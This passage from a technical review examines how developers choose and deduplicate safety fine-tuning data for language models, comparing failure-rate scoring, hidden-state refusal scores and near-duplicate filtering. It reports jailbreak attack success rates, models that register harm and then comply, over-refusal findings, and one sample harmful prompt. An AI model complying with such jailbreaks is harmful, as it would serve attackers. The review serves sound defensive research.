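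However, the pilot compares failed prompts with solved ones, whereas a developer deciding what to prune needs to compare failed prompts alone with failed and solved prompts together. The pilot shows that failed prompts are more useful than solved ones, but solved prompts might still help. It also measured only attack success, so it would have missed an increase in over-refusal like the one Gupta and colleagues found. Zhang and colleagues considered the two-way split too coarse and replaced it with a score computed from the model's internal activations.

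### The same filter in larger pipelines

Other teams have built failure scoring into longer training procedures. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses it to choose prompts for reinforcement learning on reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before answering. Several responses are sampled for each prompt, and a grader model scores them on four points: whether the reasoning assesses the safety of the request, whether the whole response is free of harmful content, whether the reasoning and the answer agree, and whether the answer offers something useful. Prompts with lower average scores are treated as more difficult.

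This measure is broader than the failure rate, because a response can lose points for a curt refusal as well as for a harmful answer. Sun and colleagues drop the prompts that the model already handles well and sample from the rest at random, favouring a moderate difficulty that they set according to the model's size. In their training curves, the reward converged with prompts chosen this way but not with randomly chosen ones. The comparison can't separate the benefit of removing easy prompts from that of avoiding very hard ones, because the method does both. They applied the full method to models of up to 671 billion parameters, far larger than is usual in these studies.

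Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DT-Guard*, trained a classifier that labels prompts and responses as safe or unsafe, so for them a failure is a wrong label. After a first round of supervised fine-tuning, they ran the classifier three times on each training example and used the result to decide what to do next:

- They skipped examples that it labelled correctly all three times.
- They used further supervised fine-tuning, with written-out reasoning, for examples it got wrong every time.
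- They used direct preference optimisation for the rest, pairing the classifier's own correct and incorrect outputs.

The reason is that preference training needs at least one good output, and the classifier never produces one for an example it always fails. The classifier's average F1 score, which combines missed harms and false alarms on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.860 before these two stages to 0.864 after the supervised stage and 0.878 after the preference stage. Most of the gain therefore came from examples on which the classifier was inconsistent. Liu and colleagues didn't test the effect of keeping the mastered examples.

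### Sampling error and judge error

A failure rate computed from K rollouts is an estimate, so the model may sometimes fail on a prompt even if none of the K rollouts failed. If the true failure rate is p and the rollouts are independent, the probability of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^K. The table shows how often a prompt would wrongly look solved.

| True failure rate | K = 4 | K = 16 | K = 64 |
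|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 98% | 92% | 73% |
| 2% | 92% | 72% | 27% |
| 10% | 66% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 6% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

With four rollouts, a developer would discard 92% of the prompts that have a true failure rate of 2%, and 6% of those on which the model fails half the time. With the three runs that Liu and colleagues used, an example that the classifier gets wrong 10% of the time would count as mastered 73% of the time. Low failure rates matter because attackers can try again. At a failure rate of 2%, fifty attempts have a 64% chance of producing at least one harmful response.

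The ranking is also uncertain. The standard error of an estimated failure rate is √(p(1 − p)/K). For a true rate of 10%, this is 15 percentage points at K = 4 and still 3.75 points at K = 64. Many prompts near the 9% cutoff in Gupta and colleagues' experiment could therefore have fallen on either side of it.

Extra rollouts reduce sampling error, but they also give the judge more chances to label a safe response as harmful. If the judge mislabels 0.1% of safe responses, a prompt on which the model never fails would still show at least one failure with probability 1 − 0.999^64, or about 6%, at K = 64 rollouts, compared with 0.4% at K = 4. If the judge mislabeled 1% of safe responses, the probability at K = 64 would be 47%.

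False alarms, or safe responses judged harmful, could account for a good part of the pool that Gupta and colleagues called usable. On the 8B model, about 470 prompts failed exactly once and 2,607 never failed. A false-alarm rate of just under 0.3% would produce that many single failures even if the model had never responded harmfully to any of these prompts. Gupta and colleagues don't report a false-alarm rate for their majority vote. If three judges each mislabeled 3% of safe responses and their errors were independent, their majority vote would mislabel about 0.26%. But classifiers built for the same task are likely to share some mistakes, which would make the vote less reliable.

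*SAFECHAIN* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared four judges with human labels on 272 responses from reasoning models. Llama Guard, the most accurate, agreed with the human labels 88.2% of the time, while a program that searched for refusal phrases agreed 70.2% of the time. These figures combine false alarms with missed harms and come from long, difficult responses, so they don't measure the false-alarm rate directly. But they suggest that a judge could easily raise false alarms on at least a few responses in a thousand.

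Ranking offers some protection against training on prompts the model has effectively solved. Prompts the model fails once in 64 rollouts rank last, so the Hard arm had not reached them when the team measured it. The Random arm had, and they would have made up about a fifth of its prompts. Some of them may have been effectively solved, so the difference between the arms could partly reflect the low value of solved prompts.

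Another option is to require two failures before keeping a prompt. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1% and 64 rollouts, this would cut the share of truly safe prompts that get through from 6% to 0.2%. However, 63% of prompts with a true failure rate of 2% would then look solved.

Neither method helps if a judge makes the same mistake repeatedly. For example, if a model's refusals tend to quote the harmful request, a judge might mislabel most of them as failures, which would move the prompt to the top of the ranking. It is therefore worth reading a sample of the highest-ranked prompts and responses before training on them.

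Failure rates also depend on how the developer samples responses. When Jiang and colleagues raised the temperature to 1.2, the share of prompts that one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model answered safely all five times fell from 30% to less than 20%. Gupta and colleagues scored their prompts at a temperature of 1 but tested the trained models with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. A prompt that counts as unsolved at a temperature of 1 may never fail under greedy decoding.

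### Prompts on which the model always fails

Gupta and colleagues dropped the prompts that the model always failed on, but they suggest recovering them by having a safer model write a response, the target model reword it in its own style, and the judges check the result. They lost only a handful of prompts, because both their models had already received extensive safety training. The loss would probably be larger for many reasoning models. When Jiang and colleagues tested R1-7B, a small model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning, it responded safely to only about half of a sample of disguised harmful prompts from WildJailbreak.

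In *UnsafeChain*, Tomar, Nakov and Wang (2025) built a dataset around such failures. They ran prompts through R1-8B, a similar model, and selected those whose responses Llama Guard labelled unsafe. GPT-4.1 then wrote a new response to each prompt, with reasoning and a final answer, and Llama Guard checked that it was safe.

The resulting dataset has 13,604 training examples. Of these, 10,000 come from WildJailbreak and 213 from StrongReject, a set of requests that violate common usage policies. The rest are mostly mathematics, coding and factual questions, added to preserve general ability.

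Tomar and colleagues describe their hard prompts as ones that always produce harmful output, but their pipeline diagram shows one check of one response. By the arithmetic above, one response is weak evidence of whether the model always fails on a prompt or only sometimes. They count only 126 of the StrongReject items as unsafe, so the full dataset also contains prompts that passed. They call the new responses corrections, but the instruction they print includes the prompt without the failed response, so GPT-4.1 writes its answer from scratch.

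Jiang and colleagues followed the opposite rule when they built the SafeChain dataset. They took 50,000 prompts from WildJailbreak, split equally among plain harmful, disguised harmful, plain harmless and disguised harmless requests. The teacher model, R1-70B, a larger model from the same family, wrote five responses to each prompt. They kept a prompt only if Llama Guard judged all five responses safe, and chose one at random as the reference response. The final set has 40,000 examples, including 9,297 of the original 12,500 disguised harmful prompts and 8,591 of the 12,500 plain harmful ones.

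Tomar and colleagues trained three reasoning models on both datasets and on two subsets of their own. One subset has 1,000 examples whose original responses were unsafe or false, and the other has 1,000 drawn at random from the full set. The table shows the percentage of safe responses on WildJailbreak (WJ) and StrongReject (SR).

| Training data | 8B: WJ | 8B: SR | 7B: WJ | 7B: SR | 1.5B: WJ | 1.5B: SR |
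|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.8 | 31.6 | 60.8 | 32.0 | 38.4 | 9.0 |
| SafeChain | 68.0 | 42.5 | 62.4 | 26.5 | 50.8 | 13.0 |
| UnsafeChain, full | 77.2 | 49.0 | 74.8 | 58.0 | 64.8 | 48.0 |
| UnsafeChain, 1,000 failed | 73.6 | 44.0 | 62.0 | 30.0 | 35.2 | 9.0 |
| UnsafeChain, 1,000 random | 65.6 | 35.0 | 61.6 | 26.0 | 37.2 | 7.0 |

The full UnsafeChain set beats SafeChain in every column. Tomar and colleagues credit the hard prompts, but the datasets also differ in size, subject matter and the model that wrote the responses. UnsafeChain, unlike SafeChain, also includes training prompts from StrongReject. The two datasets gave similar results on JailbreakBench, which neither draws on. The three models scored 59.7%, 52.3% and 53.0% after training on UnsafeChain, and 59.0%, 54.3% and 51.0% after training on SafeChain.

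SafeChain also did worse here than in its creators' own tests. Jiang and colleagues reported that it raised R1-7B's StrongReject score from 36.4% to 53.4%, whereas Tomar and colleagues saw a fall from 31.9% to 26.5%. Tomar and colleagues list several possible reasons, including a shorter response limit and training only a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model.

The two subsets of 1,000 examples offer a better test of selection because they share a source and a response writer. On the 8B model, training on the failed examples gave 73.6% safe responses on WildJailbreak, compared with 65.6% for the random ones. The difference was small on the other two models, and on the smallest model it favoured the random examples. Tomar and colleagues found the failures with the 8B model, so this pattern would be expected if a failure score is useful mainly for the model that produced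 it. With 250 test prompts, though, an 8-point difference is only about twice its standard error. The StrongReject results are harder to interpret because the failed subset contains 126 prompts from that source, while a random thousand would contain about 16.

### Filtering by the teacher's success

Tomar and colleagues argue that SafeChain mainly trains models to respond safely to prompts that are already safe. But the filter was applied to R1-70B, not to the models being trained. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, R1-70B gave safe responses to 67.2% of WildJailbreak's disguised harmful prompts, and R1-7B to 49.6%. R1-7B must therefore still fail on many prompts that R1-70B handles reliably.

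Filtering prompts by the teacher's success mostly checks the quality of the reference response. If the teacher is safe five times out of five, the response chosen for training is probably safe too. The filter doesn't measure how often the target model fails, which determines whether that model needs the example. Prompts that the teacher handles and the target model fails on are especially useful, because they come with a good response that the target model would rarely produce. SafeChain keeps these prompts, but it also keeps those that both models handle. Applying the same five-out-of-five rule to the target model would keep exactly the prompts that failure-rate scoring removes.

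The teacher filter removes some of the most valuable prompts. It discards a prompt if even one of the teacher's five responses is unsafe, but prompts on which a 70-billion-parameter model sometimes fails are likely to be difficult for a smaller model too. Training needs only one safe response per prompt, so a developer could keep any prompt for which the teacher produced at least one, as Gupta and colleagues did with the target model's own rollouts. The judge's accuracy would then matter more, because a single response mislabelled as safe could become a reference response.

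An experiment by Jiang and colleagues suggests that the choice of prompts explains little of SafeChain's weakness. They trained the same models on the same 40,000 prompts but used safe responses written by GPT-3.5, which contain no long reasoning. R1-7B then gave 95.2% safe responses on StrongReject, compared with 53.4% after training on SafeChain. However, its score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, fell from 39.3% to 14.5%, whereas after training on SafeChain it was almost unchanged at 39.6%.

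The GPT-3.5 responses may have worked largely by teaching the model to skip its reasoning. When Jiang and colleagues forced the untrained R1-7B to leave its reasoning section empty, it responded safely to 99.7% of StrongReject prompts. Changing the training responses but not the prompts moved the StrongReject score by more than 40 percentage points, while Tomar and colleagues' failed and random subsets differed by at most 9 points on the same benchmark.

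Sun and colleagues found that a model trained on SafeChain refused 2% of harmless test prompts, compared with 4.7% for the same model without safety training. The training raised the share of safe responses to harmful prompts only from 51.7% to 59.3%. More than half of SafeChain's examples are harmless requests with helpful answers, which probably explains much of the low refusal rate. Tomar and colleagues did not measure over-refusal, so it isn't clear whether UnsafeChain's advantage on harmful prompts comes with the same over-refusal as the Hard-Mixed arm's.

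## Scoring examples from the model's internal states

Estimating a failure rate takes many responses per prompt, because each response only counts as a failure or not. Another approach is to score a response using the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes for each token at each layer. This gives a graded score from a single response. For example, a judge may label both a flat refusal and a warning followed by some discussion of the topic as safe, but the hidden states for the two replies will differ.

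Hidden states may also help explain why a model complied with a harmful request. The model may have failed to detect the harm, or it may have detected the harm and complied anyway, and the reply can look the same in both cases.

### Recognising harm and refusing

A refusal score measures how closely a hidden state resembles those that accompany refusals. Most refusal scores build on the idea, introduced in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), that one direction in a chat model's hidden states largely controls whether it refuses. Adding this direction to the hidden states made models refuse harmless requests. For example, one declined to describe the health benefits of yoga, saying the information could be dangerous.

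A score based on a model's hidden states may reflect whether the model will refuse a request rather than whether it recognises the request as harmful. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares hidden states at two positions. At the last token of the user's request, the states group by whether the request is harmful. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the formatting that chat software adds, they group by whether the model will refuse, so a harmful request that the model is about to accept has a hidden state similar to that of a harmless one.

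To test this, they asked models whether a harmless request could cause harm. Shifting the hidden states along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while shifting them along the refusal direction mostly left it at "No". They also found that some jailbreaks weaken the refusal signal but leave much of the harmfulness signal intact.

Two later papers found the same separation in other models. Both measured it with cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. In the multilingual model that *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) examined, harmful and harmless requests differed most in the middle layers, while the change that accompanies refusal grew into the late layers. The cosine similarity between the harmfulness and refusal directions never exceeded 0.10. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model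 Knows* (2026) reports a cosine similarity of 0.16 for GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI.

If the aim is only to detect harmful replies, a classifier that reads the text is more accurate than one that reads the model's hidden states. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (Guan, Chen and Pan, 2026) compared four hidden-state classifiers with two that read text, on responses from a 32-billion-parameter model. Each threshold was meant to flag 1% of safe responses. On new responses, the hidden-state classifier with the best overall ranking caught 89.6% of the harmful ones and wrongly flagged 3.9% of the safe ones. Qwen3Guard, which reads text, caught 95.1% and wrongly flagged 2.1%. The hidden-state classifiers needed much less compute, since the model had already computed their input. But their lower accuracy matters for selection, because false alarms can fill a training set with prompts the model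 already answers safely.

### How DataRx ranks examples

Li and colleagues use a separate network, a sparse autoencoder, to extract interpretable features from hidden states, then select examples by those features. DataRx, by Zhang and colleagues, uses hidden states to score refusal, which allows a finer ranking than the two-way split in their pilot. Developers mix the selected examples into the data for fine-tuning on an ordinary task.

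DataRx first computes reference points for refusal and compliance. Zhang and colleagues took 100 harmful requests, five from each of 20 categories, each with a refusal and a compliant answer. They ran the target model over all 200 request-response pairs and recorded the final token's hidden state in every layer. In each layer, the refusal centre is the average over the 100 refusals, and the compliance centre is the average over the 100 compliant answers. Because both sets of answers respond to the same kind of request, the difference between the centres mainly reflects the responses.

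For any other request and response, the refusal score at one layer is

score = cos(hidden state, refusal centre) − cos(hidden state, compliance centre)

where cos is cosine similarity. The overall refusal score is the average over all layers, since earlier studies disagree about which layer works best. The target model then answers each candidate prompt once, and the example's ranking depends on

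safety adaptation score = refusal score of the reference response − refusal score of the model's own response

Suppose the reference response has a cosine similarity of 0.72 with the refusal centre and 0.58 with the compliance centre, averaged over the layers. Its refusal score is the difference, 0.14. If the model's own reply has similarities of 0.60 and 0.70, its refusal score is −0.10, and the example gets 0.14 − (−0.10) = 0.24. If the model had refused with a score of 0.17, the example would get −0.03 and rank far lower.

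Zhang and colleagues print several scored examples, three of which appear here with rounded scores:

| Request | Reference response | Model's own response | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deface Mount Rushmore | Refusal, 0.140 | Warning, −0.100 | 0.240 |
| Rob the Louvre | Refusal, 0.148 | Refusal, 0.172 | −0.024 |
| Slip an insect into someone's food | Helpful answer, −0.108 | Refusal, 0.164 | −0.271 |

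The model already appears to handle the Louvre prompt well, and the method correctly ranks it low. The method also ranks the insect example low because its reference response is worse than the one the model already gives, a common error in BeaverTails.

The Mount Rushmore example, which ranks near the top, is less convincing. Zhang and colleagues say the model's reply contained harmful suggestions, but the part they quote calls defacing the monument illegal and "not a good idea". In the other top-ranked example they print, the model advises against insulting someone's appearance. Many judges would label both excerpts safe. A high score can therefore mean the model gave a warning instead of a stock refusal, and training on such examples would teach it to refuse more bluntly. The 100 highest-ranked examples also tend to have short reference responses.

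The score is graded, but it comes from one response, so a prompt that the model fails on 10% of the time will usually rank low. Hidden states show how closely that response resembles a refusal, not how often the model refuses.

### DataRx compared with other selections

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on seven tasks, including mathematics, medical questions and translation. They added one safety example for every hundred task examples, or about 70 to 100 per run. The table shows attack success rates when the safety examples came from BeaverTails, averaged over the seven tasks and three sets of harmful test prompts.

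| Safety examples | Llama3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.24% | 19.06% | 78.75% |
| Random | 59.23% | 50.08% | 88.31% |
| Longest responses | 50.19% | 56.74% | 86.44% |
| Refusals, balanced by harm category | 27.89% | 22.65% | 71.72% |
| DataRx | 13.70% | 12.29% | 62.43% |

The main result is the drop from 59.23% with random examples to 13.70% with DataRx on Llama3-8B. But random examples are a weak baseline, because they left the model much less safe than using no safety examples. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to noise in BeaverTails. They also restricted DataRx to refusals of harmful requests, while the random selection could include anything in the dataset. The gap therefore reflects both the score and the removal of unsuitable examples.

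The category-balanced baseline is fairer because it has the same restriction. It uses one classifier to find refusals of harmful requests and another to label the type of harm, then draws equally from each type. It reached 27.89%, which closes about 31 of the 46 percentage points between random selection and DataRx without using the model's hidden states. The remaining 14 points are still substantial, and DataRx did better than this baseline in 20 of the 21 combinations of model and task. Compared with adding no safety data, it lowered attack success on Llama3-8B by 6.5 points.

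The balanced refusals also left Llama3-8B less safe than using no safety data did, which is odd because genuine refusals of harmful requests shouldn't make a model less safe. The classifier may have let some harmful answers through, and even a few could matter in a set of 100 examples. DataRx ranks examples with unconvincing refusals low, so part of its advantage over the baseline may come from better data cleaning.

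An ablation by Zhang and colleagues helps to separate these effects. They removed the model's own response from the scoring, ranked examples by the reference response's refusal score alone, and compared the top 100 with the top 100 from the full method. With Aegis as the source, the attack success rate on Llama3-8B was 3.36% with this simpler ranking and 0.67% with the full method. With BeaverTails, the rates were 6.74% and 3.22%. The full method also had a lower average attack success rate for the other two models on both datasets.

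Cleaner references can't easily explain this result, because the reduced version picks the most refusal-like references available. This is the paper's best evidence that measuring what the target model already does improves selection. However, most of the gain on Llama3-8B with Aegis came from one test set, HarmBench, where attack success fell from 6.5% to zero, while on DirectHarm4 it rose from 1.5% to 2%. Zhang and colleagues don't name the task they fine-tuned on for this test. They also report no version that uses a text judge's verdict on the model's own response, so it is unclear whether the hidden states add any useful information to an ordinary failure label.

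The methods differ less on cleaner data. With Aegis, random examples brought Llama3-8B's average attack success rate down to 7.50%, balanced refusals to 6.04% and DataRx to 4.31%. Code generation alone accounts for about two-thirds of the gap between balanced refusals and DataRx. Another table in the paper gives 6.54% for random selection and 5.48% for DataRx on the same model and dataset, a gap of 1.1 points instead of 3.2. Zhang and colleagues report no repeated runs, so differences this small may be due to chance.

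Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), who devised the category-balanced baseline, did repeat their runs in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*. They drew safety examples from a pool of 2,483 whose responses were already mostly safe, and added them to 20,000 ordinary instructions for Llama 2 7B. Without safety examples, the attack success rate was about 58%. With 150 examples, it averaged 27.39% (plus or minus 3.67 points) for random selection and 20.39% for category-balanced refusals. With 500 examples, the averages were 8.70% for random selection and 7.79% for balanced refusals. Random selection worked well on this mostly safe pool, and the benefit of careful selection shrank as the number of examples grew.

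GR-SAP generates synthetic safety examples. When training examples were selected at random from its output, attack success rates were 11.99% on Llama3-8B, 9.97% on Qwen2.5-7B and 53.67% on Mistral-7B. Selecting them with DataRx reduced these rates to 3.40%, 4.73% and 50.33%. The improvement on the first two models suggests that DataRx's benefit isn't limited to datasets as noisy as BeaverTails, although this comparison has no category-balanced baseline.

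### Refusal probes and the refusal cliff

Reasoning models write many tokens before they answer, so a developer can follow the refusal score through the reasoning. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, did this with a linear probe, a small classifier that multiplies each number in a hidden state by a learned weight and adds up the results:

refusal score = σ(w · h + b)

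Here h is the hidden state, w holds the weights, b is a constant, and the sigmoid function σ turns the total into a probability of refusal. The probe was trained on refusals of harmful prompts and ordinary answers to harmless ones. Its input was the last layer's hidden state at the end of the reasoning. It classified more than 95% of held-out examples correctly.

Yin and colleagues then applied the probe to every token of the models' reasoning about harmful requests. In models with poor safety, the probe's score rose and levelled off about as high as in safer models. It then dropped sharply over the last few tokens, in the fixed text that marks the end of the reasoning. The researchers call this drop the refusal cliff. Safer models, such as Qwen3-Thinking, showed little or no drop. The cliff shrank when the researchers cut the reasoning short.

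Yin and colleagues conclude that the unsafe models intend to refuse during their reasoning and that something suppresses this intention at the end. But their probe may detect harmful topics rather than an intention to refuse, because all of its refusal examples had harmful prompts and all of its other examples had harmless ones. The plateau would then show only that the model recognises the harm, which Zhao and colleagues found to be separate from refusing. DataRx avoids this problem by comparing refusals and compliant answers to the same kind of harmful request.

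Yin and colleagues also used the probe to find attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, that lowered the refusal score at the cliff. When they switched off 3% of the heads, the attack success rate fell below 10%. So the probe can locate parts of the model that affect whether the model refuses, even if the probe also detects other things.

### Selecting by the size of the drop

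Cliff-as-a-Judge, their selection method, gives each training prompt a misalignment score equal to the plateau minus the refusal score at the end of the reasoning. The prompts with the largest drops go into the training set. These three invented cases show how it works:

| Plateau | Final score | Drop | Likely behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.70 | Registers harm, then complies |
| 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.05 | Refuses |
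| 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.10 | Complies without registering harm |

The method selects the first case and rejects the second, which the model already handles correctly. It also rejects the third, where the model fails. A failure-rate filter would keep the first and third cases. Yin and colleagues expect suppressed refusals to be the easiest to repair, since the model already detects the harm. But a jailbreak that hides its purpose well enough may never produce a high plateau, so a developer who selected only by the drop could leave out the tactics the model is worst at detecting.

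The Cliff-as-a-Judge score also does not depend on the reference response, so the developer has to verify the responses separately. DataRx, by contrast, penalises an example whose reference response is a poor refusal.

Yin and colleagues tested the method on 40,000 examples from WildJailbreak's training set. They compared it with a keyword filter for unsafe cases and a filter that used Llama Guard as a judge. The table shows attack success rates on JailbreakBench (JBB) and WildJailbreak (WJ) for two reasoning models.

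| Training data | Examples | 8B: JBB | 8B: WJ | 7B: JBB | 7B: WJ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 32.0% | 19.0% | 31.2% | 38.0% |
| Full set | 40,000 | 2.5% | 2.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Keyword filter | 21,566 | 1.0% | 5.2% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| Judge filter | 5,616 | 4.0% | 6.5% | 1.5% | 1.8% |
| Cliff-as-a-Judge | 700 | 5.0% | 6.0% | 3.0% | 6.0% |

Training on 700 examples, less than 2% of the set, removed most of the successful attacks. Yin and colleagues call the result comparable to full training, which is fair relative to the untrained models. But 3% to 6% of attacks still succeeded, compared with 1% to 2.5% after full training. On the 7B model, six times as many WildJailbreak attacks succeeded as after full training. The judge filter did better than Cliff-as-a-Judge in three of the four columns, but it used eight times as many examples.

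The experiment doesn't show that the cliff score is why 700 examples were enough. Yin and colleagues did not train on 700 random examples, and they did not cut the keyword or judge selections down to that size. The selected sets in the table all differ from one another in both size and selection method.

Evidence on what a random set would achieve is mixed. In Pham and colleagues' experiment, 500 random examples cut attack success from about 58% to under 9%. But when Tomar and colleagues trained their 8B model on 1,000 random examples from UnsafeChain, its WildJailbreak results barely improved. They updated only a small set of added parameters, whereas Yin and colleagues updated the whole model, so neither result settles the question.

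The smaller set also did less damage to general ability. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the 7B model scored 45.4% before safety training, 44.7% after the 700 examples and 42.9% after the full set. But Yin and colleagues used a batch size of four, so 700 examples produce 175 updates and 40,000 produce 10,000. With so few updates, a random 700 might have preserved the model's abilities just as well.

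### A hidden-state method with a random control

In *DOG-DPO*, Zhang, Nian and colleagues (2026) selected 30,000 preference pairs from about 259,000 and compared them with 30,000 randomly chosen pairs, a comparison that Yin and colleagues left out. They represented each pair by the difference between the model's average hidden states for the better and the worse response, and favoured pairs with large differences that pointed in varied directions. These differences measure how far apart the two responses are, but not whether the target model already prefers the better one.

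On Llama-3.2-3B, the average attack success rate was 25.4% before training, 18.9% after training on the random pairs, 3.4% after the selected pairs and 2.3% after all 259,000 pairs. The choice of examples mattered less on an 8B model, where attack success on WildJailbreak fell from 51% to 7% with 30,000 random pairs and to 3.5% with the same number of selected pairs.

The team also tried ranking pairs only by the size of the difference, without regard to variety. Attack success on WildJailbreak rose from 10.5% to 25.5%, and the team attributes this to the top-ranked pairs being too similar and too easy. DataRx and Cliff-as-a-Judge also score each example separately, so they face a similar risk. If a pool contains fifty rewordings of one request that the model handles badly, all fifty can rank near the top.

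## Removing near-duplicates and covering more kinds of harm

Even if a model fails on all fifty rewordings of a request, most of them can be redundant, because after training on the first few, the model has little left to learn from the rest. Neither a failure-rate score nor the hidden-state scores reveal this redundancy.

Duplicates also distort the training objective. Suppose a set has N distinct examples with losses ℓ₁ to ℓ_N, and the first example appears m times. Then

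average loss = (m·ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓ_N) / (N + m − 1)

The gradient has the same factor m, so m copies of an example have the same effect as one copy with m times the weight. In a set of 1,000 distinct examples, each has 0.1% of the weight. If one of them appears fifty times, its share is 50/1,049, or 4.8%.

Near-duplicates have almost the same effect as exact copies, because their gradients are almost the same. *TuneAhead* (2026), which predicts fine-tuning results from a short trial run, reports that the model's parameters move little in trials on data with many near-duplicates. In a synthetic pool, near-duplicates give extra weight to whatever the generator happened to repeat, not necessarily to the rare and dangerous kinds of request that a developer may have good reason to emphasize.

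### Exact, fuzzy and embedding-based removal

The simplest method deletes only identical text. *CuratorKIT* (2026), a toolkit for preparing fine-tuning data, computes a fingerprint of each example with the hash function SHA-256 and removes examples whose fingerprints match. Changing a single letter produces a different fingerprint, so this method doesn't detect reworded requests.

Fuzzy matching splits each text into small pieces, such as words or runs of three characters, and measures how many pieces two texts share. The usual measure is Jaccard similarity, the number of pieces found in both texts divided by the number found in either. If the similarity exceeds a threshold (0.85 by default in CuratorKIT), the program deletes one of the two texts.

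Comparing every pair would take too long, since the 262,000 items in WildJailbreak form about 34 billion pairs. MinHash avoids this. It applies a hash function to every piece of a text and stores only the smallest result. The probability that two texts have the same smallest result equals their Jaccard similarity. Repeating this with many hash functions gives each text a short signature, and the program compares only texts whose signatures agree on a whole block of values.

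This makes the cut-off gradual. *ManufactuBERT* (2025), a paper that covers cleaning web pages about manufacturing, used 20 blocks of 20 values, so a pair with similarity s agrees on at least one block with probability 1 − (1 − s²⁰)²⁰. This probability is 93% for a similarity of 0.9, 21% for 0.8 and under 2% for 0.7.

Because fuzzy matching depends on shared wording, it misses paraphrases, as *DecomposeRL* (2026) notes about a collection of claims for fact-checking. It can also delete prompts that share a template but differ in meaning, as *Fine-T2I* (2026) notes about machine-written prompts for image generators. Both projects therefore used embeddings, vectors that a separate model computes to represent a text's meaning, and deleted items whose vectors had a high cosine similarity. To save time, ManufactuBERT's pipeline first sorted the vectors into 1,000 clusters and compared documents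 only within a cluster. This step and MinHash together removed about 80% of the documents.

The right threshold is hard to know in advance. DecomposeRL used a cosine similarity of 0.70 and Fine-T2I used 0.8, while *CuraWeb* (2026) gives 0.95 as an example of common practice for web text. These numbers aren't comparable because, as CuraWeb points out, the same value corresponds to very different degrees of similarity in different embedding models. A developer has to read some pairs near the threshold to see what it would delete.

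The order of the data also matters, because DecomposeRL's program keeps the first item in each group of similar items and drops the later ones. For a safety pool, it would make more sense to keep the prompt with the highest failure rate or the best reference response.

### Near-duplicates with opposite answers

In safety data, changing one word can reverse the correct response. *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?* (2026) includes pairs of prompts in which a language model changed a few words of a harmful request to make it harmless. In one pair, the harmful prompt is "Write a script that can exploit vulnerabilities in a software or operating system", and the harmless version replaces "exploit" with "identify". A model should refuse the first request and write the script for the second.

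Each prompt has 12 distinct words, and they share 11 of the 13 that appear in either, so their Jaccard similarity is 11/13, or 0.846. A word-based filter with a threshold of 0.7 would delete one of them. A threshold of 0.85 would keep both, but adding "Please" to each raises the similarity to 12/14, or 0.857, and the filter would then delete one. In general, replacing one of n distinct words leaves a similarity of (n − 1)/(n + 1). At a threshold of 0.85, any two prompts of 13 or more distinct words that differ in only one word therefore count as duplicates, and many jailbreak prompts are far longer than that.

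If the harmful prompt comes first in the file, the program deletes the harmless one, which is the most important example. The model then learns to refuse a request for a script about software vulnerabilities, with no example to show that the word "exploit" was the reason.

Embedding similarity doesn't reliably distinguish harmless rewordings from changes in meaning. In one example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), a long sentence about research grants had a cosine similarity of 0.96 with a version that changed "may" to "may very well", and 0.98 with its negation. Any threshold low enough to remove the reworded version would also remove the negation.

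That is a single sentence, but *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026) found the same pattern in a larger test. In all 180 comparisons, reversing a statement with a small edit moved its embedding less than restating it faithfully in new words. This was mostly due to word overlap, since the reversals had an average Jaccard similarity of about 0.72 with the original and the restatements only 0.06. When overlap was controlled, the reversal moved the embedding more than the restatement in 29 of 36 comparisons. So embeddings do reflect a reversal, but a difference in wording can easily outweigh it. In a safety pool, where overlap isn't controlled, harmless counterparts are often small edits of harmful prompts, while paraphrases of a harmful prompt may share few words with it. A similarity threshold will therefore tend to delete contrasting examples and keep redundant paraphrases.

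The simplest remedy is to compare harmful prompts only with other harmful prompts, and harmless ones only with harmless ones. Including responses in the comparison also separates the two vulnerability examples, because a refusal is very different from a script. But it makes unrelated harmful prompts look more alike if they share a stock refusal.

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes a safety classifier, puts each harmful prompt and its harmless counterpart in the same set when dividing data between training and testing. A deduplication program could similarly keep or delete both. *Safety for Whom?* supports keeping them, since adding such pairs sharply reduced refusals of harmless prompts close to the boundary. In one pair, both prompts name the same event, but one asks for a factual explanation and the other asks the model to argue for a position.

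### Choosing prompts greedily for coverage

A pool without duplicates can still have gaps. It might contain a thousand very different prompts about fraud and none about stalking. Coverage selection addresses such gaps directly. The developer lists each prompt's features, such as topics or tactics, and looks for the k prompts that together contain the most distinct features.

Finding the best k prompts in a large pool is impractical because there are too many combinations to check. The usual shortcut is a greedy algorithm, which first picks the prompt with the most features, then repeatedly picks the prompt that adds the most new ones. A near-duplicate of a chosen prompt adds almost no new features, so the algorithm passes over it without a similarity threshold.

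Greedy selection can miss the best set of prompts. Suppose prompt A involves fraud, hacking, forgery and blackmail, prompt B involves fraud, hacking and stalking, and prompt C involves forgery, blackmail and poisoning. If we need two prompts, the greedy algorithm selects A and then either B or C, which covers five kinds of harm, while B and C together cover six.

There is a limit to how badly it can do. Let OPT be the number of features that the best k prompts cover, and C the number covered so far. The best k prompts would together add at least OPT − C new features, so at least one of them would add (OPT − C)/k. The greedy choice adds at least as many. Each pick therefore leaves a gap at most 1 − 1/k times as large as before, and after k picks the gap is at most

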